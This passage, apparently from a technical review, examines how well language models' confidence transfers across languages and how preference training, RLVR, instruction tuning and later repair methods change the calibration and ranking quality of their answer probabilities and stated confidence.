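Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether a signal of correctness learned in one language works in others. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with questions in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They took up to 5,237 questions per language from MKQA and 4,215 that can be answered without options from Global-MMLU, another translation of MMLU. GPT-4.1 models graded the answers and agreed with human graders on about 90% of a sample, but they were less reliable in Japanese, where they tended to mark correct answers as wrong.

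The probe takes a weighted average of the activations from all layers, with weights learned in training, and converts it into a probability with one linear layer. One version uses the activations at the end of the question, and the other uses those at the end of the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3 with the second version, trained only on French.

| Language | MKQA, accuracy | MKQA, ECE | MKQA, AUROC | Global-MMLU, accuracy | Global-MMLU, ECE | Global-MMLU, AUROC |
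|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (in training) | 18% | 0.12 | 0.82 | 27% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.20 | 0.82 | 26% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| English | 26% | 0.22 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.24 | 0.73 | 23% | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.16 | 0.80 | 22% | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 22% | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The probe still ranked answers usefully in every new language, though usually not as well as a probe trained in that language. The gap was largest in Japanese on MKQA, where the French probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a Japanese probe had about 0.87.

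Kyriakou and colleagues then trained probes in each of the six languages and tested them in the others. Their main finding is that ranking carried over best between related languages with the same script, while calibration carried over best when the model's accuracy was similar in the two languages, as one would expect from a base-rate shift.

The results for the French probe fit this only loosely. On MKQA, Qwen3 was as accurate in Spanish as in French, but the probe's ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20. On Global-MMLU, accuracy fell from 27% in French to 22% in Russian. By the formula for a base-rate shift, that difference can add at most about 7 points to the ECE, but the ECE rose by 26 points. An ECE of 0.42 at 22% accuracy means that the probe was badly overconfident in Russian, while a probe trained in Russian had an ECE of about 0.14. The activations must therefore differ between the languages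 in a way that distorts the level of the probe's confidence.

The version that reads the question was better calibrated than the other in eight of the ten tests in new languages, with an ECE of 0.21 in the Russian case, but it never ranked the answers better. Both versions had worse Brier scores in all ten tests than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy in that language. A developer could use such a probe in a new language to decide which answers to check first, but would need some graded answers before treating its output as a probability.

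Removing the middle layers from the probe made it worse, while removing some late layers occasionally made it better in new languages, perhaps because those layers carry information specific to French. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found that a model's signal of what it knows lies in the middle to upper-middle layers, and that linear methods can transfer it between languages. Both results suggest that confidence training in English could build on a signal that other languages share, but they don't show that a model would use this signal when it writes its confidence as a number.

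For comparison, Kyriakou and colleagues also tested untrained stated confidence by asking Qwen3 in each language for a number from 0 to 100. On Global-MMLU, these numbers ranked the answers about as well as the French probe did, with an AUROC of 0.72 or 0.73 in Spanish, Russian and Japanese. Their ECE was between 0.57 and 0.63 on Global-MMLU and up to 0.72 on MKQA. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was between 74% and 85% in every test, although it never got more than 26% of the answers right. Training in English could greatly reduce the ECE just by lowering every number, so a direct test of transfer would have to report AUROC as well.

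### A confidence threshold set in English

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, examined what happens in other languages when a developer uses English questions to set the confidence threshold below which answers go to a person. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option, on the same questions in 14 languages. They measured confidence as the probability of the top option, not as stated confidence.

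Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. The largest loss was in Tamil, where accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. A base-rate shift produces this lag even in a well-calibrated model, but confidence also became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC fell from 0.89 in English to an average of 0.87 in the other languages, and to 0.85 in Tamil.

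Du and colleagues set each model's threshold for accepting answers so that 95% of the accepted English answers were right. With the same thresholds, 92.6% of accepted answers were right on average in the other languages and 90.0% in Tamil.

| Questions | Threshold set on | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 850 | 43 | 150 |
| Tamil | English | 800 | 80 | 200 |
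| Tamil | Tamil | 600 | 30 | 400 |

Setting a new threshold in Tamil restores the accuracy but doubles the number of questions passed to a person. On average across the languages, the models accept 73% of questions at 95% accuracy, compared with 85% in English.

Setting the new threshold requires few graded answers. On questions not used to set it, accuracy among accepted answers averaged 93.7% with 50 graded answers per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. Temperature scaling with 500 answers per language reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the temperature fitted in English made the models underconfident by 2.1 points. Neither a new threshold nor temperature scaling can recover the lost AUROC.

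Choosing a different base model can help more. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A model's rank on the English leaderboard only moderately predicted its accuracy across the 14 languages.

Du and colleagues also fine-tuned three base models, which comes closest to the missing direct test. They trained each on 24,000 questions, either all in English or with half spread over the 13 other languages. The training loss is the logarithmic score of the probability the model gives to the right option. This is a proper scoring rule, so it trains confidence as well as accuracy. The last column shows how much more overconfident the model was outside English than in English.

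| Base model | Training questions | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy outside English | Extra overconfidence outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | None | 85.4% | −2.8 points | 3.0 points |
| | English | 86.8% | −3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| | 14 languages | 87.4% | −2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Qwen3.8 | None | 83.2% | −6.0 points | 2.5 points |
| | English | 86.4% | −5.3 points | 0.9 points |
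| | 14 languages | 85.7% | −4.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 | None | 84.8% | −5.1 points | 2.5 points |
| | English | 88.2% | −5.2 points | 1.2 points |
| | 14 languages | 88.5% | −4.5 points | 1.8 points |

Training in English alone reduced the extra overconfidence in all three models. Du and colleagues treat differences below 1 point as noise, so only the two Qwen models clearly improved. Adding other languages did not reliably help further, except perhaps for Gemma. This is encouraging for English confidence training, but the models only assigned probabilities to listed options, which is easier than writing a calibrated number after a free answer.

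English training can also do damage that only shows up in tests in the other language. When Du and colleagues added English examples of judging whether a retrieved text is relevant, Qwen3.8's accuracy on that task fell from 94% to 67% in Tamil but changed by no more than 3 points in English. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* that instruction tuning on widely used languages could raise a model's confidence in languages with little training data, with hardly any gain in accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, helped in their experiments but made the extra overconfidence worse in Du and colleagues' experiments.

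Yang et al., in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found that adding a small set of translated training examples improved the calibration of question-answering models outside English. Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same test questions, and models were more accurate on questions translated by a language model in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test, accuracy was 94.1% with human translations and 97.7% with machine translations. A developer who checks confidence only on machine-translated questions will therefore probably underestimate the gap between English and other languages.

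### Agreement instead of grades

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) calibrates confidence without grading any answers. Its method, BASC, has the model answer each training question twice and records only whether the two answers agree. One comparison gives little information about a single question, but over many questions the average equals the average chance of agreement. BASC trains a small predictor of agreement on the model's activations, then uses separate pairs of answers to fit a rising step function that converts the predictor's scores into probabilities. In use, the model answers once, and the confidence comes from the predictor rather than from the model's text.

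Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems, in eight languages. They split the languages into two groups in four ways, for example into Romance languages and others, and used each group once for training and once for testing.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, untrained | 0.175 | 0.195 |
| Token probabilities of the whole response | 0.135 | 0.169 |
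| The same, adjusted using agreement | 0.081 | 0.153 |
| BASC with a trained predictor | 0.076 | 0.139 |
| Agreement among 100 further answers | 0.045 | 0.079 |

Most of the reduction in ECE came from the adjustment alone, which lowered the error of the token probabilities from 0.135 to 0.081. The trained predictor added little to calibration but improved the Brier score, so it probably ranked the answers better. The eight languages include Arabic and Indonesian but none with as little training data as Swahili or Tamil, for which the other studies found larger losses.

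BASC needs no grades, so a developer could avoid the shift by collecting pairs of answers in the new language. But the model may repeat mistakes more often in a language it handles poorly, and agreement between its answers would then overstate its accuracy.

### Accuracy, signal or wording

Lower accuracy clearly accounts for part of the gap, but Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* that it isn't the only cause. They sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return option probabilities. The services had to choose what the user wanted from 59 options, with a confidence threshold of 90%. When the request was for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 98%, 52% and 30%, so only the English version passed.

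Among requests that a service got right in both languages, the English version passed more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. Yao and colleagues also recalculated how many requests would pass if the service were right 75% of the time in every language, keeping the pass rates of right and wrong answers unchanged. This removes the base-rate shift, but English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points.

The lower confidence was not a calibration error, at least for gpt-6-luna, because its ECE in every language was within 1.8 points of its 4.0% in English. To stay calibrated, a model that is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones has to be less confident in the right ones. A weaker ability to tell them apart therefore explains these results better than a badly set level of confidence. It also fits the lower AUROC that Zhou and colleagues and Du and colleagues found outside English.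 Confidence training in English could at best make the model's stated confidence reflect this weakness.

Translating the requests into English first reduced the gap at the 90% threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. The model stayed the same, so much of the weakness seems to come from reading the language rather than from missing knowledge. Some disadvantage remained after translation. When Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to allow 5% errors, English still had more requests accepted.

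There is much less evidence about the wording of confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites linguistic research showing that Japanese speakers commonly use softeners such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. A model trained to write "I think" for 60% in English could translate the phrase correctly into Japanese, but a Japanese reader might take it as ordinary politeness. Percentages avoid this problem, but the percentage a model states can still vary with language. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), Llama 70B rated the difficulty of encyclopedia texts and stated its confidence as a number. It was more accurate on the French texts than on the English ones (95% against 89%) but less confident. Lower accuracy therefore can't explain the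 lower confidence in French, though a weaker signal might.

None of these studies separates the language of the question from the language in which the model states its confidence. An experiment could do so by giving a model trained in English the same Tamil questions twice, asking for its confidence once in Tamil and once in English. If the confidence stated in English ranked the same answers clearly better, the problem would lie in expressing confidence in Tamil. If both rankings were equally poor, the model would more likely have only a weak signal of whether its answers are correct.

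## Preference training and other training that comes afterwards

A model that has learned to state its confidence may go through further training, most often preference training, which uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In one form, developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judged pairs without a separate reward model.

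There is good evidence that preference training damages the calibration that answer probabilities acquire in pretraining. People often confuse this with the claim that preference training erases stated confidence that a developer has taught on purpose. That claim is plausible, but so far it is only an inference from other findings.

### Why one claim doesn't imply the other

Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. Pretraining teaches a model to match frequencies in text, which favours giving the two answers probabilities near 60% and 40%. In reinforcement learning, if a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a model that gives the first answer with probability *q* has an average reward of 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards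 100%, although its chance of being right is still 60%. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that preference training generally worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in Llama 2 70B.

Stated confidence need not rise too, since a model can give the first answer every time and still write "60%" after it. Later training would have to change stated confidence in some other way, either by rewarding higher numbers or as a side effect of other changes to the model.

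A direct test would give preference training to a model with confidence fine-tuning, then measure its stated confidence again on the same questions. The closest study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), began with models that had no confidence fine-tuning. The other studies of later training discussed below also leave out that step. A good test would also give the same preference training to a copy without confidence fine-tuning, and would report AUROC as well as ECE.

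### A reward for sounding sure

A simple model shows what could go wrong. Suppose the reward for stating confidence *c* is a bonus *b* × *c*, because the reward model likes confident responses, minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*b* × *c* − (*c* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *c* = *p* + *b*/2, or at 100% if that sum is larger than 1.

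| Bonus *b* | Best number when *p* is 30% | When *p* is 60% | When *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A small bonus for higher confidence raises every stated number by the same amount and mostly preserves their order, so calibration worsens but AUROC barely changes. A larger bonus pushes more answers to 100%, where they tie, so the ranking is lost too. Ordinary preference training has no Brier penalty, and without one, any positive bonus makes 100% the best number to state for every answer.

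Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/*β*) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model with confidence fine-tuning writes "60%" after a certain answer 80% of the time and "90%" the rest of the time, and the reward includes a bonus of *b* times the stated confidence. The share of "90%" grows from 20% to only 25% if *b*/*β* is 1, but to 83% if *b*/*β* is 10. How much taught confidence survives would therefore depend on the size of the bonus relative to the strength of the penalty.

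Leng and colleagues showed that the bonus exists, but not how large it is. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and added a random confidence score to the responses, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) on a scale from 0 to 10. They recorded which version each reward model preferred. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are standalone reward models. Tulu 2 is a language model trained with DPO. It can serve as a reward model because one can compare how much DPO raised the probability of each response. The last column shows results for the Llama 3 reward model after a correction explained below.

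| Preference | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response over worse, no confidence shown | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| High confidence over low, same better response | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence over low, same worse response | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Worse response with high confidence over better with low | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

Preferring high confidence on the better response is reasonable, but both separate reward models almost always preferred it on the worse response too (third row). This bias can outweigh quality (last row). ArmoRM chose the better response 92% of the time when it saw no confidence scores, but only 41% when the worse response carried the higher score. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, so a result for one form of preference training may not hold for another.

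### What happened to the models' stated confidence

Leng and colleagues next trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 20,480 prompts. The prompts for ordinary PPO did not include a request for the model's confidence. A second version added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, and the original reward model scored the whole response, including the number. The researchers tested stated confidence on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table averages results over the 24 combinations of model, prompt and question set. PPO-M and PPO-C are the two corrections.

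| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 59% | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| PPO-M | 60% | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 60% | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Ordinary PPO raised ECE above the starting model's in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, although Leng and colleagues describe it as degrading calibration. On average, ECE fell slightly because accuracy rose. The second version fits the theory better, since the stated confidence could affect the reward. When Llama answered GSM8K questions directly, accuracy was 10.5%, ECE was 0.895 and AUROC was 0.50. A model that states full confidence on every problem would get exactly these scores.

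The starting models were already close to that point. Assuming Llama was overconfident at every confidence level before PPO, its mean confidence on the same problems was about 98%. On TruthfulQA, where confidence had more room to rise, the second version raised Llama's mean from about 87% to 99% under the same assumption. These figures show the direction in which the reward moves confidence, but not how quickly it would shift a well-calibrated confidence of 60%.

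### Two ways to correct the reward

In PPO-M, Leng and colleagues retrain the reward model on four versions of each judged pair, made by adding a high and a low confidence score to both responses. The loss trains the model to reward high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. This requires only the existing preference judgements, not answers marked right or wrong. In the earlier table, it lowered the preference for high confidence on worse responses from 94% to 38%, and the reward model still identified better responses about as well as before.

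PPO-C keeps the original reward model but removes the confidence score from the response before scoring it. If *r* is the resulting score, *m* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the model receives

*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

A response that scores one point above average gains another point if the model states 100% confidence and loses one point if it states 0%. These adjustments are reversed for a response that scores one point below average.

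Both corrections remove much of the bias, but neither gives the highest reward to an intermediate probability. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in *s*, so the reward is always highest at 100% for a response expected to score above average and at 0% for one expected to score below. PPO-M has a similar problem. With ideal training, if a response has a 60% chance of being the better one, high confidence earns log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, more reward than low confidence. The training data also contain no confidence scores between 4 and 6. A proper scoring rule such as the one in RLCR avoids this problem, but it requires answers that someone can mark right or wrong.

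The table shows that PPO-M and PPO-C lowered ECE by 5 to 6 points compared with ordinary PPO, but did not improve average AUROC. Accuracy was 60%, and if the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence after either correction was still about 90%. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, changed little. It was 8.00 out of 10 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. The gain in calibration carried over from general conversation to mathematics, science and counting questions.

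### Evidence that preference training need not do harm

Before anyone had examined the reward models, Tian and colleagues found that preference-trained models could state useful confidence without being trained to do so. They tested five models prominent in 2023 on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Most models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the frequency of the most common one in place of the answer probability. They compared this with the probability the model stated when it gave either a single guess or four guesses with a probability for each. The table shows the average ECE over the three datasets.

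| Model | Frequency of the answer | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

With one guess, stated confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often only slightly. Asking for four guesses improved calibration more, perhaps because listing alternatives leads the model to account for the chance that its first answer is wrong. Ranking did not always improve. On TriviaQA, stated confidence separated good answers from bad ones less well than frequency did for both Claude 1 and Llama 2.

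Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability within the same finished models. They did not compare stated confidence before and after preference training, so their result does not show that it survives that training, as is sometimes thought. Both measures could have got worse, with answer probability suffering more.

Preference training can also teach calibration directly if the training pairs favour responses whose confidence suits their answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced LACIE for this purpose in 2024. Leng and colleagues' similar method, CDPO, adds two terms to the usual preference loss, one favouring high confidence on better responses and the other low confidence on worse ones. They used it to further train a version of Mistral 7B that had already been through DPO. As a control, they continued ordinary DPO on the same data. The figures are averages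 over the six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 59% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| After DPO | 60% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Further ordinary DPO | 61% | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| CDPO | 61% | 0.22 | 0.63 |

The original DPO training hardly changed stated confidence, and further ordinary DPO improved it. More than half of CDPO's reduction in ECE therefore came from the extra data, though the new terms account for most of the improvement in AUROC. CDPO did worse than the control on SciQ, where the model gets almost 90% of the questions right. With direct answers, its ECE there was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the control. Lower confidence probably helped on the hard sets and hurt on this easy one.

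Preference training will probably inflate stated confidence if it favours confident wording on good and bad responses alike, but it can make stated confidence more accurate if it favours confident wording only on good responses.

### Instruction tuning and ordinary fine-tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to carry out requests. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice question sets. They chose each model's answer by its probability, then asked the model in a second prompt how likely that answer was to be right. The table gives averages over the nine comparisons.

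| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 75% |
| Mean stated confidence | 54% | 80% |
| ECE of answer probability | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The ECE of answer probability rose in all nine comparisons, while the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. Whether calibration appears to worsen or improve therefore depends on which of the two researchers measure.

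The improvement in the calibration of stated confidence depends a good deal on the starting level of that confidence. On ARC-Easy, Llama was right 82% of the time both before and after tuning, but its mean stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. Its confidence was 33 points too low before tuning and 8 points too high after, so its ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.09. On MMLU, a similar rise took its confidence from 16 points too low to 23 points too high, and its ECE rose. Stated confidence increased in all nine comparisons. The same increase would make a model with calibrated stated confidence overconfident, but these base models had not been trained to state calibrated confidence. Released instruction-tuned models have often had preference training as well, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

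Ordinary fine-tuning on a new task can also change how well confidence ranks answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering or mathematics, and 12 ways of deriving confidence from token probabilities or from the variation between outputs, none of which is stated confidence. The study uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which the paper calls calibration but which measures ranking. The ratio is 1 if rejecting the least confident outputs first removes the worst ones in the ideal order, and 0 if doing so works no better than random rejection.

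The ratio worsened in 112 of the 216 combinations and improved in the other 104, and 90 of these 216 changes were statistically significant. The ratio dropped by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next. The paper concludes that fine-tuning changes calibration substantially and in an unpredictable direction.

The even split may partly reflect a scoring error, however. For all 18 pairs of model and task, the reported change for average token probability is almost exactly the opposite of the change for average token entropy, for example 0.209 and −0.208. The two measures contain nearly the same information, but high entropy means low confidence. If the calculation treated high entropy as high confidence, it would produce these opposite changes and count the same improvement once as better and once as worse. The split is therefore weak evidence that the direction of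 the changes is unpredictable, but the changes are large enough to justify checking any confidence measure again after fine-tuning.

### RLVR and the probability of the final answer

Damani and colleagues found that RLVR, another common later stage, worsened untrained stated confidence on new questions. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied its effect on answer probability instead in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples, either from CommonsenseQA or from OpenAI Moderation, a set of prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. OpenBookQA and XSTest are datasets of the same two kinds that were not used for training. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, averaged over the three models.

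| Question set | Untrained | Supervised | RLVR | RLVR with a corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (in training) | 75% / 0.23 | 76% / 0.07 | 80% / 0.19 | 78% / 0.13 |
| OpenBookQA | 86% / 0.12 | 87% / 0.05 | 91% / 0.08 | 93% / 0.03 |
| OpenAI Moderation (in training) | 79% / 0.19 | 86% / 0.04 | 89% / 0.11 | 89% / 0.08 |
| XSTest | 80% / 0.19 | 83% / 0.09 | 85% / 0.15 | 85% / 0.10 |

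RLVR lowered ECE here only because the models got more answers right. Accuracy and ECE add up to nearly 100% both before and after training, so the models gave almost every answer a probability near 1. They were already poorly calibrated before RLVR, so RLVR did not cause the problem. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers gave much better calibration, including on the new sets.

Yaldiz and colleagues explain the failure with two experiments. They first sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models and found that at least 94% of the final answers had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no responses with moderate answer probability to favour. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite choice. The model switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases and gave the new answer a probability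 near 1. This supports Damani and colleagues' explanation for inflated answer probability, which is that the model merely repeats the conclusion of its reasoning.

Their corrected loss treats the answer token separately from the rest of the response. The target for that token is 100% after a right answer and an equal probability for each of the *K* options after a wrong one. ECE was lower than with ordinary RLVR on all four sets, but the targets have an upward bias, much like the bonus *b*. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, its average target is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*K*, so with two options, a 60% chance becomes an average target of 80%. At the accuracies in the table, this bias alone would leave a perfectly trained model about 6 points overconfident on OpenAI Moderation and 7 on XSTest, which is most of the error that remained.

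### Protecting or restoring calibration

The safest course is to leave confidence fine-tuning until last. There is direct evidence that it works on finished models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, which Steyvers and colleagues trained after OpenAI had completed its own training. A developer who needs more preference training afterwards can try to protect the skill during that stage or repair it later.

Mixing requests for confidence into the later stage is not enough on its own to protect calibration. When Leng and colleagues added the requests without correcting the reward, calibration was worse on average than with no requests. Llama's MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.00 to 7.81. Further tests suggested that this drop came from repeating the same instruction too often, so varied wording may help.

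The bonus model gives a rough idea of how much properly scored confidence data one would need. Suppose a share *f* of the training responses receive the Brier penalty and the rest receive only the bonus *b*, and the model states confidence in the same way in both. The best number is then

*p* + *b*(1 − *f*)/(2*f*),

or 100% if that is larger than 1. With a bonus of 0.2, a quarter of the data would leave the model 30 points overconfident, half would leave it 10 points overconfident, and 80% would leave it 2.5 points overconfident. Correcting the bonus itself is therefore likely to be cheaper than outweighing it. The closest experiment is that of Wang and colleagues, who followed CalibSFT with reinforcement learning, but their reward scored stated confidence on every question. Nobody in these studies mixed graded confidence examples into DPO or into training with an ordinary reward model.

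*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CALM, a method for repairing calibration after preference training. It works on answer probabilities, not stated confidence, and has two linked objectives. The inner objective trains the model on correct answers while adjustable factors scale and shift each token's score. The outer objective tunes these factors on separate questions, without using their answers, so that the model spreads its probability more widely. The inner objective is meant to keep the outer one from reducing accuracy too much.

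Jin and colleagues trained four preference-trained models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from four other sets. The test questions therefore differed from the training data in both subject and format.

| Model | ECE, no repair | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy, before and after CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
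| Vicuna, 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

CALM lowered ECE in all four models, while temperature scaling raised it in two. Mistral's ECE improved the most, but its accuracy fell by 8 points, and results for Mistral and Llama varied noticeably between repeated runs. Llama's average score on five general tests of language ability also fell by almost 6 points.

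The order reversed when Jin and colleagues calibrated and tested on questions from the same sets. Temperature scaling then beat CALM on every model, with an ECE between 0.02 and 0.06, and didn't change any answers. A developer who can grade a sample of the new questions should therefore try this simple correction first. CALM is more useful when no such sample exists, but it depends on the model being overconfident, because its outer objective always pushes towards less certainty.

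The advantage was smaller for free-form answers. Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, both sets of factual questions. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. Average calibration error was 0.085 without repair and 0.067 with CALM.

It is unclear whether any of this would restore stated confidence. Spreading probability over more tokens would make a model write a wider range of percentages after the same answer, but CALM's objectives don't tie those percentages to the chance of being right. CDPO is closer to what a developer would need, since it starts from a model that has finished DPO and improves the confidence numbers that model writes. However, Leng and colleagues used it to teach the model a skill it had never had, rather than to recover one it had lost.
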